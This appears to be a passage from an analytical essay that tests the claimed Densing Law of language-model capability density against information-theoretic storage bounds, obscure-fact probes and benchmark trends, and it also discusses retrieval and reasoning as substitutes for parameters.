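Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, doubling about every 4.6 months. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability developers get from a given amount of training computation, so training a small model for longer does not count as progress. This growth is slower than the Densing Law's rate, as one would expect if better methods explain much of the growth in density and longer training explains some of the rest. The estimate cannot confirm the law's rate and, like the law, it depends on benchmarks.

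Prices are more direct evidence for the law's practical claim that a fixed level of performance quickly becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which supports that claim. But like the preprint's own price data, this figure reflects several causes, so prices could fall at this rate even if density grew much more slowly than the law says.

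In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) measures progress by loss instead of benchmark questions. It calculates from OpenAI's data that the loss of the company's base models on OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The calculation does not hold the number of parameters fixed, so it yields no density, and it covers only OpenAI's closed models. Still, it shows that the pace of progress can change abruptly, which is a reason not to treat a growth rate measured between 2023 and 2025 as a constant.

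## Can density keep rising?

A file of n bits can take 2ⁿ different forms, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ different collections of facts. The same is true of a language model's weights. Suppose a model with W parameters of b bits each must store the answers to N unrelated questions, and each question has V equally likely answers. There are V^N possible answer keys but at most 2^(bW) different models, so a model that can store any key needs

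bW ≥ N · log₂ V

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) proves a version of this bound for any type of model with a fixed number of bits per parameter. For example, a date of birth within a span of 200 years carries about 16 bits, so a million of them take at least 16 million bits, or a million 16-bit parameters. Better data or training cannot lower this minimum, because unrelated facts have no pattern to exploit.

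### How much a parameter holds

Real models store much less than the bound allows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. They drew the birth dates, universities and employers at random, so they knew how many bits the facts contained. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, a model stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever its size or shape. After 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit. Rounding the weights to 8 bits left the 2-bit figure unchanged, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so the 8-bit models had already reached about a quarter of the hard limit.

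Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so extra precision adds little capacity. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. They measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, with signs of levelling off.

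Basareh and colleagues also report that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The bound still applies, because their models had a separate token for every entity, and the table of token embeddings grew in proportion to the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, the table held 99 percent of all parameters. They also cite a proof that roughly √N parameters are enough for N facts. By the counting argument, a thousand parameters could hold a million yes-or-no facts only if each parameter had about a thousand bits of precision.

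### Where the trend would lead

Xiao and colleagues set no end date for the Densing Law. If density keeps doubling every 3.5 months, the size needed to match one of today's 7-billion-parameter models shrinks as follows:

| Time from now | Parameters needed | Hard limit with 16-bit weights | Storage at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 billion | 112 billion bits | 14 billion bits |
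| 1 year | 650 million | 10.4 billion bits | 1.3 billion bits |
| 2 years | 60 million | 970 million bits | 120 million bits |
| 5 years | 48,000 | 770,000 bits | 97,000 bits |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain. If a model held that much, the smaller model that the law predicts will match it a year later could not store it all, even if it used every bit of its weights. The 48,000-parameter model could hold at most about 48,000 birthdays. Factual recall therefore cannot follow the law for long once models are reasonably full.

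Today's models may store far less knowledge than they could. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special label, much like a website's name, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. This tenfold gain required no added parameters and equals almost a year of growth at the law's rate. Better training can therefore raise factual density until it reaches the ceiling.

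The bound concerns knowledge in general, and a benchmark tests very little of it. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions with four options each, so its answer key takes only about 28,000 bits. In principle the 48,000-parameter model has room for the key, though it would also have to recognise the questions. A benchmark score could therefore keep rising after broad knowledge had stopped growing.

Reasoning is different because one procedure can answer an unlimited number of questions. A model that can multiply doesn't need to store the value of 2¹⁰⁰, to take an example from Morris and colleagues. Basareh and colleagues found a small-scale version of this effect. In one of their datasets every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings, and in another some facts followed from two others, as a grandmother follows from a mother and her parent. With thoroughly tuned training settings,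 models were able to use these patterns and needed fewer parameters than they did for random facts. With lighter tuning, the structured facts took as many parameters as the random ones.

Nobody knows how few parameters good reasoning requires. There must be some minimum, because if the trend continued for nine and a half years, a model with less than one parameter would match the 7-billion-parameter model, but we can't tell from this where growth will stop. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10¹³. They compare the roughly 10²⁴ operations in a human lifetime of learning with 10²⁹ for a then-hypothetical GPT-6, a gap of five orders of magnitude, and add another 4 to 12 for improvements on the brain. They call this a rough research note,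 and because it concerns training computation, it doesn't give a minimum model size.

Some sources of past growth, such as longer training, may run out much sooner. With the refitted Chinchilla coefficients, unlimited training text would raise the density of the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example only from 2.7 to about 6, little more than one doubling. With DeepMind's original coefficients, the ceiling is too high to matter in practice. *LLMs as Noisy Channels* proposes a less optimistic formula, in which training a model for too long, or compressing it, can make it worse.

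### A test on obscure facts

If facts do not compress, newer models should store no more facts than older ones of the same size. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this with 1,400 factual questions, 200 at each of seven levels of obscurity. Some ask when a museum or bridge opened, and others ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven levels.

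For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀ N + β₂ · months

where N is the total number of parameters. With size alone in the regression, β₁ is about 0.149, so a tenfold larger model scores about 15 points higher. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or about 0.0129 a month. The revised version of the paper finds +0.0013, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. That is 0.13 percentage points a month instead of 1.29, and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

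The interval can also be turned into a doubling time. At its upper limit, density on these questions would double every

0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 0.0033 ≈ 13.6 months

The central estimate corresponds to almost three years, so the data are consistent with some progress in storing facts, but much more slowly than the law predicts.

The result depends on counting all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. When Li counted only the active ones, the gain rose to 0.0084 a month, about two thirds of the law's prediction, which would mean a doubling time of a little over five months. He argues that total parameters are the right measure because these models store facts in all their experts. Allen-Zhu and Li's findings support this. Their models with 32 experts used 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models. The six models below 1 billion parameters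 raise a smaller doubt. Without them, the trend is +0.0020 a month and close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Sturgeon and Chan reran the first version of the study and found serious faults. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers had the same name. That version also deducted points for wrong answers, and its code raised negative scores to zero at each level of obscurity, although the paper stated that it did not. This inflated small models' scores most, because they guess more. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since removed 89 questions and stopped deducting points, and his new estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates this unstable are weak evidence of any particular closed model's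 size.

The time trend, however, stayed nearly flat in every check. Sturgeon and Chan allowed for differences between vendors and between model families, left out the variants that reason before answering, removed the open models used to grade the questions, and scored the answers with and without the adjustment. The trend was always within 0.004 a month of zero, while they put the law's prediction at 0.0117. Newer models might know more but refuse to answer more often, which would hide their progress. But the trend is nearly flat both in the first version, which scored a refusal above a wrong answer, and in the second, which scores them the same, so refusals probably do not hide a large gain.

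Sturgeon and Chan conclude that the test refutes the law only for rare facts, because the law was never meant to cover factual recall. They are right about the scope of the result, but the law still partly reflects factual knowledge. MMLU, one of its five benchmarks, tests a good deal of it, though mostly the kind found in textbooks.

A flat trend is also weaker evidence for a physical limit than it looks, because the test samples a few facts and does not measure how full a model's weights are. Developers may have had little reason to teach small models the opening dates of obscure bridges and used the available capacity for code and mathematics instead. The counting argument shows that a ceiling exists, but Li's data show only that models have not been getting better at storing obscure facts, not whether they are near that ceiling.

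### Do skills compress while facts do not?

Li's main evidence that the law does hold for skills such as reasoning is a comparison with public benchmarks, using scores that developers reported themselves. He fitted the same kind of regression to each:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Open models | Gain at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |
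| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across academic subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

The tests that require the most reasoning improved fastest, which fits his theory. But to convert a monthly gain into a doubling time, we need to know how many points a larger model would add. For density to double every 3.5 months, doubling a model's size would have to add about 7 points on GPQA Diamond and only 2 on MMLU. The Llama 2 models gained about 7 points on MMLU per doubling in size, and at that rate the MMLU gain implies that density doubles about once a year. The true doubling time is probably shorter, because models near the maximum score gain less from extra size, but the table does not confirm the law's rate.

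Training aimed at the benchmarks could also explain the pattern. Developers know the public reasoning benchmarks and have reasons to train for them, while nobody was preparing models for a new set of questions about bridges and little-known researchers. If such training inflated reasoning scores and nothing else changed, those scores would rise while recall of obscure facts stayed flat. The 7-point advantage on MMLU that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced to targeted training is as large as a year of the gain in the table. Li's comparison changes both the kind of ability tested and the developers' opportunity to prepare, so it cannot separate their effects.

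SimpleQA helps a little because it is public and factual. If developers had inflated all public scores equally, SimpleQA scores should have risen too. But ten models is a very small sample, and short factual questions may be harder to train for than multiple-choice science. A much better test would give the same 100 models a set of new, private reasoning problems. If newer models also beat older models of equal size on those problems, that would be strong evidence that skills are compressible.

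The distinction is plausible even without that test, and it would change the shape of the trend. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language. Suppose, for illustration, that a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2 billion for facts and 5 billion for everything else, and that only the 5 billion halves every 3.5 months. An equivalent model would need about 2.5 billion parameters after one year and just over 2 billion after two. Density would rise quickly at first and then level off at 3.5 times its starting value. Nobody has measured the real shares, and a network's parameters may not divide cleanly into them.

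### Moving work outside the weights

A small model does not have to remember everything if it can look things up. Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. *Position* (2026), a paper on business uses of language models, argues that such external knowledge bases are necessary because finite weights cannot hold unlimited world knowledge. This is true of a model of any size, so it does not show when a small model needs retrieval. A simpler, practical argument for retrieval is that adding a document to a database is easier than adding parameters to a model.

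A model that uses retrieval still needs stored information, but keeps it outside its weights. The 14 billion bits in the earlier example would fill at least 1.75 gigabytes on a disk, and ordinary searchable text would take much more. A 60-million-parameter model with 16-bit weights fills only 0.12 gigabytes. If such a model matched a much larger one by searching the database, its capability density would be calculated as if its 60 million parameters alone had produced the improvement. The same problem arises when a model uses a calculator or runs a program. Li therefore excluded models' benchmark scores when they used search or other tools.

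Longer reasoning replaces parameters with computation, but it does little for missing facts. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning and found that reasoning raised scores on his questions by an average of 2.3 points, about as much as making a model 40 percent larger would. The gain was greatest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure ones, which suggests that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored but cannot supply facts it never learned.

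Reasoning helps more with questions that combine several facts. To name the mother of a film's director, a model must first identify the director. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a model that answers such questions without writing out the steps needs a minimum number of bits in its weights, and that this minimum depends on how much information each token's embedding holds. The theorem does not apply to a model that writes out the steps, because such a model can look up one fact at a time. It must still store the individual facts and generate more text.

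Capability density does not account for the computation a model uses to generate its answers. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters that matches an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. If it writes 2,000 tokens per answer and the reference model writes 100, then at about two operations per parameter per token, it uses 8 trillion operations per answer and the reference model uses 1.6 trillion. The denser model needs a quarter of the memory for its weights but five times the computation. Comparing computation per answer, which Xiao and colleagues would prefer in this case, would require a new reference curve and could give a different doubling time.
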